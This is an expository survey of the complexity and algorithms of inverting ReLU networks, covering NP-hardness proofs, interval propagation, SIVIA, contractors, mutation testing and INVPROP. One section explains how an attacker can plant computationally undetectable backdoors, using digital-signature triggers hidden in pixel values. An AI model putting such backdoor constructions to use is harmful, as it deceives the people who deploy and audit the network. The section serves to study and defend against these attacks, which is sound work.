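The second half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP, a property called *NP-hardness*. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Small groups of units can imitate the logic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

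| Group | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 − x | Turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) | Gives 0 if all three inputs are 0, otherwise 1 |
| AND of m clauses | y1 + … + ym | Equals m only if every clause gives 1 |
| 0-or-1 test | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | Gives 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1 |

The formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D) gives a network with four inputs. The target output is a sum of 3 and a 0 from each of the four 0-or-1 tests. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) produces this output, so the formula is satisfied when B and C are true and A and D are false.

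The tests are essential because the network accepts any real number. If every input were ½, the three terms of each clause would add up to 1.5 and every OR group would give 1. The sum would then reach its target for every formula, even a contradictory one. Katz and colleagues had tried to keep x within ε of 0 or 1, for some small ε, by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and ε. However, this expression is 0 throughout the middle of the range, so x = ½ passes. The test in the table is Sälzer and Lange's repair. It equals |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later published a different repair.

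An algorithm that quickly answered the inverse question for every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the conditions only limit each input and the output separately. They also show that it is NP-hard when networks can have several layers and outputs but every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed negative rational number or a fixed positive one. This holds for any choice of the two numbers.

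Limiting the number of ReLU units makes the problem easy in theory. With 20 units, for example, it requires solving at most about a million linear programs, however many inputs the network has.

### Few inputs

The networks built from 3-SAT formulas have one input for every variable, and the problem is somewhat easier for networks with few inputs. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane. With a hundred hidden units, the lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of on and off units never occur.

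With d inputs and n units in each of L hidden layers, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power Ld. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves a linear program in each. Its running time is proportional to the number of regions times a polynomial, which is polynomial for any fixed number of inputs and layers. But the number of inputs is in the exponent, so the method quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units and ten inputs, n to the power d is 10³⁰. An algorithm whose time grew like 2ᵈ·n² would need only about 10⁹ steps.

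Froese and colleagues prove that no such improvement is possible if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. This is the unproved assumption that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in time 2ᵒ⁽ᵛ⁾, where o(v) stands for anything that grows more slowly than v. Their theorem concerns whether the output is positive for some real-valued input. It applies to ReLU networks with one output and any fixed number of hidden layers, from one up, even if all the added constants are zero. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can decide this for these networks in time ρ(d)·Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾, where N is the number of bits in the network's description and ρ is any function. This rules out a running time of 2ᵈ·n², for example.

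The proof for one hidden layer starts from a well-known hard problem. Given a graph whose nodes have k different colours, the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all linked to one another. Froese and colleagues number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. The network has one input per colour, which is meant to hold the number of the node chosen for that colour. Some units produce a spike of height 1 whenever an input equals the number of a node of the right colour. Others produce a spike whenever two inputs add up to the sum for a linked pair. For three colours, the output reaches 6 (three nodes and three links) if the graph contains the required nodes, and never exceeds 5 if it does not. After subtracting 5, the output can be positive only if the graph contains those nodes.

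Froese and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor.

### Narrow networks

Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if depth is unlimited. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study how many units each layer needs for the problem to be NP-hard. They consider ReLU networks with rational weights, one input x between 0 and 1, and any number of layers. Deciding whether the output satisfies a linear condition, such as f(x) = 0, for some x is NP-complete if each hidden layer has four units. It takes polynomial time if each has one unit. The cases of two and three units are open, although three are enough for NP-hardness if x must come from a certain finite set. The paper is dated 6 October 2026, so other researchers have had almost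 no time to check the proof.

The construction stores an assignment of true and false to the variables in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, 7/16 = 1/4 + 3/16 means that the first variable is true and the second is false. The network reads the digits one at a time and keeps a second number that records which clauses are still unsatisfied. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid codes, which the network needs because its output cannot jump as the input x moves from one code to the next.

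The hard part is that x can be any number between 0 and 1, and most such numbers are not valid codes. To recognise the valid ones, Bournez and colleagues start from this rule: multiply the number by 4, then subtract the whole-number part if it is 1 or 3, and otherwise return 1. A result of 1 then stays at 1. After n rounds, the result is 0 for the 2ⁿ valid codes of length n and for no other number. For example, 7/16 becomes 3/4 and then 0, whereas 0.3 becomes 0.2 and then 1. The rule has jumps, so a ReLU network can only approximate it. The approximation also gives 0 for some numbers close to shorter codes, and a further group of units changes these numbers into valid codes.

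Such a network is very deep because it reads every digit once for each clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses requires 40,000 readings, and each reading takes several layers.

### Random noise on the weights

Although all these constructions use carefully chosen weights, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the difficulty does not generally depend on exact coincidences that any small disturbance would destroy.

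In the theorem, an opponent chooses a network with weights and added constants between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, is then added to each of these numbers, and the result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and cut off at −2 and 2. Suppose an algorithm always answered correctly, and its expected running time was polynomial in the network's size and the number of digits for every network the opponent might choose. Then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm with a small probability of error, which most researchers think is false. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and at most three inputs to each hidden unit.

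The proof works because the gap between the largest outputs in the yes and no cases grows with the size of the formula. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Johan Håstad had already proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from formulas in which u is at least m/10. With 600 clauses, the largest output in these two cases is either 200 or at most 180, and the question is whether it exceeds 190. The noise also shifts the output, but the probability that it changes the answer is at most e to the power −m/8, which for 600 clauses is less than 10⁻³².

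The theorem covers only this low level of noise. Much stronger noise might make the problem easier, but it might also spoil what the network had learned.

### Networks that compute one-way functions

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that difficult networks exist. Cryptography offers a way to produce many of them, each with a witness known to its maker.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. If someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. People rely on candidates such as SHA-256, which turns a message into a string of 256 bits.

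A computer evaluates a one-way function with a circuit of logic gates. Froese and colleagues note that ReLU networks of sufficient depth can simulate Boolean formulas. The NOT and OR groups from the 3-SAT proof can replace the circuit's gates one by one, which gives a ReLU network about as large as the circuit, with a test that each input is 0 or 1. If we choose a secret random input and make its output y the target, that input is a witness. A procedure that efficiently found witnesses for every ReLU network would therefore invert the one-way function. White-box access does not help, because a one-way function must stay hard to invert even when everybody knows its code.

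The argument also applies to procedures that only decide whether a witness exists, because one can use such a procedure to find a witness by repeatedly halving the input set. Fixing the input bits one at a time finds a 256-bit input in at most 256 calls.

Unlike the NP-hardness proof, this argument shows that typical instances are hard, not only the worst ones. It needs a stronger assumption, since one-way functions might not exist even if P ≠ NP.

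### Backdoors that nobody can find

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network. The network works normally unless an input contains a particular *trigger*, in which case it gives the output the attacker wants. Looking for the trigger is an inverse problem.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable. According to the summary in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), an attacker can plant a backdoor so that the network is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, which means that no efficient test can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing. The theorem depends on standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions that certain computational problems are hard.

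Digital signatures show how a triggering input can exist and still be infeasible to find. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and others can check the signature but cannot produce one. An attacker could build a network that checks whether the last digits of an image's pixel values form a valid signature for the rest of the image, and outputs the attacker's chosen label if they do. The attacker can add this trigger to any image with a change too small to see. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find a triggering image. Someone who read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures, so a backdoor that is undetectable even on inspection also has to look like ordinary weights.

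Wurm notes that the theorem covers a particular planted construction and does not establish how hard backdoor detection is in general. Wurm's own result concerns triggers that work on every input and whose values come from a finite list. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. The extra level arises because one must decide whether there is a single trigger that produces the attacker's output when added to any input. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, this cannot be decided with a polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks, which test whether small changes to an input can change the network's answer.

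A backdoor built without cryptography may be much easier to find, and some of the text searches used on language models look for the triggers of such backdoors.

### What worst cases imply for trained networks

The hardness proofs use networks built to encode 3-SAT formulas, and networks trained for practical tasks may be easier to analyze. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units. The algorithm proved several properties of these networks, including that they always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many of the units during the search, so it had far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns to check.

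One reason this can happen is that a unit often stays on or off across a limited range of inputs. In the two-unit network, let x1 lie between 0.6 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.8 and 1. Then x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0.4 and x1 − x2 is at most −0.1, so h1 is always on and h2 is always off. One linear program is then enough to answer the question. If the range fixes 280 of 300 units in this way, about a million patterns remain.

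Sälzer and Lange correctly remark that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for NP-hardness. This is weaker evidence of difficulty in practice than it may seem, because a class of networks can contain very hard members even if almost all the networks that people train are easy. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

These theorems imply that, if P ≠ NP, every tool that always answers correctly takes more than polynomial time on some ReLU networks. A small number of inputs or a narrow architecture does not guarantee a quick answer. None of the theorems shows that ordinary training produces easy networks, so for a particular trained network one has to run the tool and see whether it finishes.

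Arguments that rely on ordinary training are also weaker when someone else supplied the network. A buyer who receives only the weights does not know how the supplier produced them, and under the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues, no efficient test of the weights can always detect a planted backdoor.

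## Interval propagation: how it works and when it applies

A short calculation with ranges instead of single numbers can show that a unit stays on or off for every input in a box. *Interval propagation* uses such calculations to search the allowed inputs. It splits them into boxes, computes a range that must contain every output from each box, and uses that range to decide whether the box lies inside or outside the preimage.

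### Interval arithmetic

The interval [a, b] contains all numbers from a to b. An operation on two intervals must return a range that covers every result of applying it to one number from each. *Test Automation for Hybrid Systems* (Badban, Fränzle and colleagues, 2006) lists the rules for sums, differences and products. The rule for ReLU follows from the fact that ReLU never decreases.

| Operation | Result for [a, b] and [c, d] | Example |
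|---|---|---|
| Sum | [a + c, b + d] | [0, 1] + [2, 5] = [2, 6] |
| Difference | [a − d, b − c] | [0, 1] − [2, 5] = [−5, −1] |
| Product | From the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd | [−1, 2] · [3, 4] = [−4, 8] |
| ReLU | [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)] | ReLU([−1, 2]) = [0, 2] |

A difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second is as large as possible, so a is paired with d. A product needs all four combinations because the signs may differ.

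If we replace every operation in a formula with its interval version, we get an *interval enclosure*, a range that contains every output the formula can produce from inputs in the box. Over the whole unit square, x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], and f = h1 − h2 lies in [−1, 1]. Software rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so that rounding errors cannot exclude a possible output.

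### SIVIA: accept, reject or bisect

The standard algorithm is SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis), which Luc Jaulin and Eric Walter introduced in 1993 to estimate the parameters of a model. In *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations* (1993), they look for all parameter values that reproduce measured data to within known error bounds, and describe their solution as "approximate but guaranteed".

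SIVIA keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the box of all allowed inputs. Garajová and Mečiar (2016), in *Solving and Visualizing Nonlinear Set Inversion Problems*, describe what it does with each box on the list:

1. Compute the enclosure of f on the box.
2. If the enclosure lies inside the target set, accept the box. Every point in it belongs to the preimage.
3. If the enclosure and the target set have no point in common, reject the box. No point in it belongs to the preimage.
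4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and put both halves on the list. If every side is already shorter than a chosen width ε, set the box aside as undecided.

The accepted boxes lie inside the preimage, and the accepted and undecided boxes together contain it. If SIVIA rejects every box, this proves that no input reaches the target. SIVIA always stops on a bounded domain, but it may leave boxes undecided, so its termination is consistent with the undecidability results.

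For the two-unit network and the target f ≥ 0.5, the enclosure of the whole square, [−1, 1], settles nothing. Neither half does any better, and a second round of bisection gives four quarters:

| x1 | x2 | Enclosure of f | True range of f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | Reject |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | Bisect |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0] | Bisect |
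| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | Bisect |

SIVIA rejects the first quarter because the output there never exceeds 0. It correctly does not reject the second, which contains exactly one point of the preimage, the corner (0.5, 1). The third contains no point of the preimage, but SIVIA cannot reject it yet because its enclosure still reaches 0.5.

### The dependency problem

In the third quarter, an output of 0.5 would require h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0 at the same input. But h1 is 0.5 only at (1, 0.5), where h2 is also 0.5, and h2 is 0 only at (0.5, 0.5), where h1 is also 0. Interval arithmetic combines the two values anyway because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on x1 and x2, each of which occurs twice in the formula.

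This is the *dependency problem*. The simplest example is x − x with x in [0, 1]. The true value is always 0, but the difference rule gives [−1, 1].

Bisection reduces the error because the values used for two occurrences of the same variable can differ by less in a smaller box. If we cut the third quarter at x1 = 0.75, the upper end of the enclosure drops to 0.25 in both halves, and SIVIA rejects both.

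The same problem delays acceptance. The square [0.75, 1]² lies wholly in the preimage, with true outputs from 0.5 to 1, but its enclosure is [0.25, 1], so SIVIA has to split it. Cutting it at x2 = 0.875 gives an upper half with the enclosure [0.5, 1], which SIVIA accepts, and a lower half with the enclosure [0.25, 0.875], which it must split again. It never accepts a box that touches the lower edge x2 = 0.75, because the enclosure of such a box starts at 0.5 − w, where w is the box's width in x1. SIVIA can therefore prove that every part of the square belongs to the preimage except a strip along this edge, which further splitting can make as thin as desired.

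Rewriting the formula sometimes avoids the splitting. On this square h1 is always on, so f is the smaller of x1 + x2 − 1 and 2·x2 − 1. Both expressions range over [0.5, 1], so SIVIA accepts the whole square without splitting it. For larger networks, linear bounds capture some of these dependencies automatically.

### What a smaller width costs

The choice of ε determines how closely the two approximations enclose the preimage. For the two-unit network, whose preimage covers 9.4% of the square, SIVIA gives these results:

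| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Area accepted | Area accepted or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9 | 4.7% | 18.8% |
| 1/16 | 17 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| 1/32 | 33 | 8.2% | 11.4% |

*Stabilization with Closed-loop DOA Enlargement* (2019) notes that, under a continuity condition, the accepted area converges to the true set as ε goes to zero. The undecided boxes lie along the border of the preimage, which is a curve, so their number roughly doubles each time their side length halves.

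Garajová and Mečiar measured the same growth when they searched for the points with sin(x) + cos(2x) ≥ y, where x and y range from −5 to 5. At ε = 0.25 their solver took 5.3 seconds and left 187 boxes undecided. At ε = 0.01 it took 98 seconds and left 2,914 undecided. Repeatedly halving a side of length 10 first gets below these two widths at 0.156 and 0.0098, so the undecided boxes at the smaller ε were 16 times narrower and about 16 times as numerous.

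The number of undecided boxes grows much faster when there are more inputs. With d inputs, the border of a region generally has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the side of each box multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d − 1). For ten inputs, that is a factor of 512.

### Contractors: running the constraint backwards

SIVIA splits many boxes and then discards most of the pieces. A *contractor* can remove some of these pieces without splitting. It takes a box and returns a smaller one or the same one, and it never removes a point in the preimage.

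The most common type is the *forward-backward contractor*. Its forward pass computes an interval for every intermediate result, as before. The contractor then restricts the output to the target set and works back through the formula, reversing each operation to narrow the intervals of its inputs. For the sum y = x1 + x2, for example, the contractor in Jaulin's *A boundary approach for set inversion* intersects the old interval for x1 with [y] − [x2], and the old interval for x2 with [y] − [x1].

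On the whole unit square, with the target f ≥ 0.5, the backward pass goes as follows:

1. The forward pass gave f in [−1, 1], and the target leaves [0.5, 1].
2. Since h1 = f + h2 and h2 is at least 0, h1 is at least 0.5. Since h2 = h1 − f and h1 is at most 1, h2 is at most 0.5.
3. A ReLU unit with a positive output passes its input on unchanged, so x1 + x2 − 1 is also at least 0.5. This means that x1 + x2 is at least 1.5.
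4. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 is at least 0.5. In the same way, x2 is at least 0.5.

One pass shrinks the square to [0.5, 1]², discarding three quarters of it without bisection. The midpoint of the remaining box, (0.75, 0.75), gives an output of exactly 0.5, so running the network once on that point confirms it as a witness.

The backward pass can also rule out boxes that the enclosure alone cannot. On [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5], the enclosure and the target share only the output 0.5, which requires h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0. The first requires x1 = 1, and the second requires x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5. No input satisfies both, so the contractor returns an empty box.

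A second pass on [0.5, 1]² changes nothing, although the smallest box around the preimage is [0.5, 1] × [0.75, 1]. *Contractor Filters* (2026) distinguishes whether a contractor is *sound*, meaning it never loses a solution, from how much it removes. Two sound contractors for the same set may return different boxes. A sound contractor that removes little takes more time but does not lead to wrong conclusions.

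Jaulin traces the lost precision to the use of boxes. If a computer could store the exact set of possible values at each step of a chain of functions, one forward and one backward pass would give the exact preimage. A single box cannot represent a preimage with two separate pieces. For x² between 4 and 16, the solutions are [−4, −2] and [2, 4], and the smallest box that contains both is [−4, 4], which includes the gap between them. Solvers therefore alternate between contracting boxes and splitting them.

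A contractor for the target only removes points outside the preimage. A second contractor for the opposite condition, here f < 0.5, can find points inside the preimage, since every point it removes must map into the target, but running both doubles the work. Jaulin proposes working backwards from the border of the target set instead, here f = 0.5. If f is continuous and defined everywhere, every border point of the preimage maps to the border of the target. Once boxes cover the preimage's border, each connected area that remains is either wholly inside the preimage or wholly outside it, and testing one point shows which.

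The condition "defined everywhere" is necessary. For example, √(x² − 1) has no real value between −1 and 1. For the target [−2, 2], the points −1 and 1 lie on the border of the preimage, but both map to 0, which is in the middle of the target rather than on its border.

### When the method applies

Interval propagation needs a formula, or a model made of formulas, and a valid enclosure for every operation in it. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance and Explaining Neural Classifier* (2022), which uses SIVIA on neural networks, notes that the algorithm works for any function with such an enclosure. Backward passes also need each step to be reversible on intervals. Jaulin gives the Fresnel integral from optics, the integral of sin(τ²), as an example of a function that can't be split into finitely many steps of the kind his contractors handle.

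The domain should be bounded, because no finite number of boxes of width ε can cover an unbounded one. A contractor can sometimes reduce an unbounded domain to a bounded one. For example, the requirement x² ≤ 16 shrinks the whole number line to [−4, 4].

The number of inputs should be small, because halving every input range once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Peleska, Fränzle and Teige, in *Symbolic Test Case Generation for Time-Discrete Hybrid Systems*, call plain splitting too slow even for problems with few variables. But the number of inputs is only a rough guide, since good contractors can make most of the splitting unnecessary.

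Finally, the target needs some thickness. Suppose we ask for f = 0.5 exactly instead of f ≥ 0.5. SIVIA can accept a box only if its enclosure is the single number 0.5, and this never happens on a box where f varies. It can still reject boxes, but it will leave a band of undecided ones around the solutions. (A ReLU network can be an exception, because it may be constant over a whole region. For the target f = 0, SIVIA accepts the box [0, 0.25] × [0.5, 0.75] at once.)

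Solvers for equations use additional tests. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) compares two such solvers, IbexSolve and RealPaver. For systems with as many equations as unknowns and isolated solutions, IbexSolve can prove that a box contains exactly one solution. It labels a box "suspect" if it can neither certify nor discard it. The number of boxes can become very large. In the experiments, one search strategy produced more than a gigabyte of output on each of 18 problems when the number was not capped.

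### Black boxes and the Lipschitz constant

A black box fails the first condition because a tester can run it only on single inputs, and no finite number of runs gives a valid enclosure. The tester could fit a surrogate to the recorded runs and propagate intervals through it, but the resulting proof would apply only to the surrogate.

A known *Lipschitz constant* can replace the formula. This is a number L such that changing every input by at most r changes the output by at most L·r. If one run at a point gives the output y, then all outputs in the box extending r from that point in each input lie in [y − L·r, y + L·r].

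The 81 grid runs of the two-unit network illustrate the gain. Their largest output was 0.889. The network has L = 2, and every point of the square lies within 1/18 of a grid point, so no output can exceed 0.889 + 2/18 = 1, which happens to be the true maximum.

The number of runs needed depends on L, the tolerance and the number of inputs. Suppose L is 10, each input ranges from 0 to 1, and we want to know the output everywhere to within 0.1. Each run then covers the points within 0.1/10 = 0.01 of the point tested, a stretch of length 0.02 along each input. Fifty such stretches cover the range from 0 to 1, so d inputs need 50 to the power d runs. Two inputs need 2,500 runs, but ten need about 10¹⁷, which would take about 3,100 years at a million runs a second.

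If every output on the grid is more than 0.1 below the threshold t, the target f ≥ t is unreachable. If some output is at least t, that run is a witness that the target is reachable. If the largest output is between t − 0.1 and t, this tolerance is too coarse to decide whether the target is reachable.

A tester can often save runs by skipping inputs that earlier results rule out. If the system's Lipschitz constant is 10, an output that misses the threshold t by 2 rules out all inputs within 0.2 of the one tested. In the worst case this does not help. A system with the same constant could output t − 0.1 everywhere except in one of the grid's small cells, where the output rises to t at the centre. Every run outside that cell gives the same result, so a tester who skips a cell cannot know whether it contains the spike.

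The tester also has to get L from a source other than test runs, such as the physics of the system. Test runs can give a lower bound on L, because two nearby inputs may have very different outputs, but they cannot give an upper bound.

### Test data for hybrid controllers

Software testers often have a specification of a system even when they cannot see its code. Badban and colleagues apply interval methods to such specifications for *hybrid* controllers, which process both on/off signals and continuous quantities.

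In an example by Peleska and colleagues, a controller reads two numbers, a and b, in every cycle and checks whether a²·exp(−b) exceeds a limit that depends on time. If the condition holds for three cycles, the controller starts to output sin(a·b). If the condition is interrupted more than ten times before that, the controller stops and sets a failure flag. Testing the failure behaviour requires a sequence of values for a and b that triggers the flag.

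Badban and colleagues divide this search into two layers. The upper layer treats the specification as a graph of states and transitions and picks a path through it. The lower layer collects the conditions along the path and searches for inputs that satisfy them all. If the lower layer finds that the first part of a path is impossible, the upper layer drops every other path that starts the same way. The upper layer chooses paths to meet a coverage goal. For example, the avionics standard requires tests of the most critical software to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

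The lower layer breaks each condition into single operations. For example, x² − 2y ≤ 100 becomes h1 = x·x, h2 = −2·y, h3 = h1 + h2 and h3 ≤ 100. It then alternates between contracting and splitting, and when a branch of the search fails, it records why. Suppose earlier steps have established that x² − 2y must be at least 6.2 whenever x ≤ 4 and y > 0. The solver tries x between −2 and 3 with y ≥ 4. Then x² is at most 9 and 2y is at least 8, so x² − 2y is at most 1, which contradicts the lower bound of 6.2. The solver adds a rule that x ≥ −2, x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 4 cannot all hold, which excludes every box inside that region for the rest of the search.

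Peleska and colleagues report that this kind of learning made their solver over a million times faster on some formulas, and that the solver could handle thousands of variables. This is a large exception to the rule that interval methods suit only problems with few inputs. It depends on the formulas having conditions that each involve few variables, and many variables that are results of earlier steps.

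The two versions differ in what they guarantee. Badban and colleagues' search is certain to find a solution if the thickness condition holds, meaning there is a solution in which every variable has an interval of allowed values rather than a single point. Peleska and colleagues' version stops at a small box in which interval reasoning has found no contradiction. This makes a solution likely but does not prove that one exists, so the method then picks concrete inputs from the box, runs the system under test on them, and checks the recorded outputs against the specification.

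Badban and colleagues say their tool was being used to test avionics and railway systems, but they give no figures for the faults it found. The reported speedups show that the solver is fast, but they don't show that its tests are better than others.

### Mutation testing of numerical specifications

*Interval Constraint-Based Mutation Testing of Numerical Specifications* (Jeangoudoux, Darulova and Lauter, 2021) compares its tests with an alternative. In mutation testing, a tester deliberately puts a small error into a copy of a specification, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. The faulty copy is called a *mutant*, and a test *kills* the mutant if its result reveals the error. A set of tests that kills many mutants should also catch similar mistakes by programmers.

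Finding a test that kills a given mutant is an inverse problem because it requires an input for which the specification and the mutant give clearly different outputs. Suppose the specification is y = x³ with a relative error of at most 10⁻⁴, x lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the mutant computes x² instead. The tool Magneto passes the condition "allowed by the specification but not by the mutant" to the interval solver RealPaver. The solver returns the box [0.88008, 0.88012], and Magneto picks x = 0.8801. At that input, the specification gives about 0.6817 and the mutant about 0.7746, a difference far larger than the permitted error.

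Magneto needs only one such input, so Jeangoudoux and colleagues changed RealPaver to stop at the first box it accepts. If RealPaver finds none, Magneto divides the smallest permitted box width by ten and tries again, until the width reaches a fixed limit.

Magneto was tested on 69 formulas from a standard collection, with an average of 179 mutants per formula. It killed 88% of the mutants on average, compared with 85% for random testing given the same amount of time on each formula. Magneto did better on 65% of the formulas and never did worse. It took 77 seconds on average, with a median of 20 seconds and a maximum of 18 minutes.

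Magneto and random testing differ little on average, but the difference is larger for certain errors. Of the 270 mutants with a wrong limit on an input's range, Magneto killed 196 and random testing killed 122. Of the 2,427 with a wrong arithmetic operator, Magneto killed 2,404 and random testing killed 2,401. Almost any input reveals a wrong operator, so a solver helps little. A slightly wrong limit affects only a few inputs, and random testing rarely generates them.

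Magneto also killed more of the mutants that allow a larger rounding error, 498 of 544 against 422. This result is weaker evidence because such a mutant allows every output that the specification allows, so no test can separate the two with certainty without the code. The tool counts the mutant as killed if the ranges of allowed outputs differ by more than a chosen margin.

Jeangoudoux and colleagues checked the surviving mutants by hand. About half were equivalent to the specification, such as b + a in place of a + b, so no test could kill them. For the rest, the solver had run out of time or precision. The thickness condition also causes trouble with equivalent mutants. The solver cannot express "strictly greater", so the condition for a + b and b + a still has solutions on the border of the allowed range, where no box fits. Magneto tries smaller and smaller boxes until it reaches its limit,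 then reports that the mutant may be equivalent or too similar for the solver to distinguish.

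## Carrying bounds backwards through a neural network

Interval propagation becomes less useful as a network gets deeper, because each layer adds to the dependency error. Suppose one layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer does the same with the results. Large added constants keep every unit on, so ReLU has no effect. Apart from the constants, the two layers together double a and b. If a and b each have a range of width 2, the true ranges after two layers have width 4. Interval arithmetic gives width 8, because it treats a + b and a − b as independent. The ratio of computed to true width doubles every two layers, so after 20 layers the computed ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

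### Enclosing each unit between two lines

This error disappears if we record each unit's value as a formula in the network's inputs instead of a range. Adding the formulas a + b and a − b gives exactly 2a. The difficulty is ReLU, which is not linear. *Linear relaxation* encloses it between two straight lines. If a unit's weighted input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

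α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Only *unstable* units, which are on for some inputs and may be off for others, need this relaxation. A unit that is always on or always off is already linear.

To bound the output from above, one starts at the output and works back to the inputs, replacing each unstable unit with its upper line if the unit raises the output and with its lower line if the unit reduces it. The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never below the network's output. Swapping the lines gives a linear function that is never above it.

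In the two-unit network, the weighted inputs of both units range from −1 to 1 over the unit square, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Since f = h1 − h2, an upper bound on f needs the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2:

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 − α·(x1 − x2).

An input with f ≥ 0.5 must make the right-hand side at least 0.5. For α = 0 this means x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and for α = 1 it means 3·x2 − x1 ≥ 1. Values of α in between give mixtures of these two conditions, so they rule out no further inputs. The two conditions leave a region with corners (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 2/3) and (1, 1), which covers a third of the square. The true preimage covers 3/32, so this over-approximation is about 3.6 times too large.

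### INVPROP: using the output condition

The calculation so far used only the limits on the inputs. The contractor in the previous section also used the target, and found that h1 is at least 0.5 wherever f is. The first unit is therefore on throughout the preimage, and we can replace its two lines with the exact formula h1 = x1 + x2 − 1. A second pass gives

f ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 − α·(x1 − x2).

Now α = 0 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and α = 1 gives x2 ≥ 0.75. Together these conditions define the preimage exactly, and its area is 3/32. The result is exact even though the unit h2 is still unstable, because an upper bound on f uses only the lower lines of h2, and h2 always equals the larger of the two. The contractor could represent its result only as a box, so it stopped at [0.5, 1]².

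INVPROP, an algorithm by Kotha and colleagues, applies this idea to larger networks. For a chosen direction c, it computes a lower bound on the weighted sum c·x over all inputs x in the preimage. Each bound excludes part of the input space, and the region left after many bounds is a convex over-approximation of the preimage. With two inputs, 40 directions spaced 9° apart cover the full circle.

With every unit relaxed, finding the best bound is a linear program. Solving a separate program for each bound on each unit would be too slow, so INVPROP moves the output condition into the quantity to minimise. For the target f ≥ 0.5, it computes a lower bound on

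c·x + γ·(0.5 − f(x))

over the whole input box, for some number γ ≥ 0. For any x in the preimage, the added term is zero or negative, so c·x there cannot be smaller than the bound. Every γ gives a valid bound, and the algorithm only has to find a good one. On the first pass over the two-unit network, with c·x = x1 + x2 and α = 0, the bound is 0 for γ = 0, 0.5 for γ = 1 and 1 for γ = 2. Beyond 2 it falls again. INVPROP adjusts γ and the α of every unit by gradient ascent, i.e. by small steps that raise the bound. If it stops early, the bound is looser but still correct.

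The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Compute a rough range for every unit from the input limits alone.
2. Start with the last hidden layer and move towards the inputs, tightening each unit's range with the help of the output condition.
3. Tighten the bound on c·x for every chosen direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bounds stop improving. If the result is still too loose, cut the input box into pieces and treat each separately.

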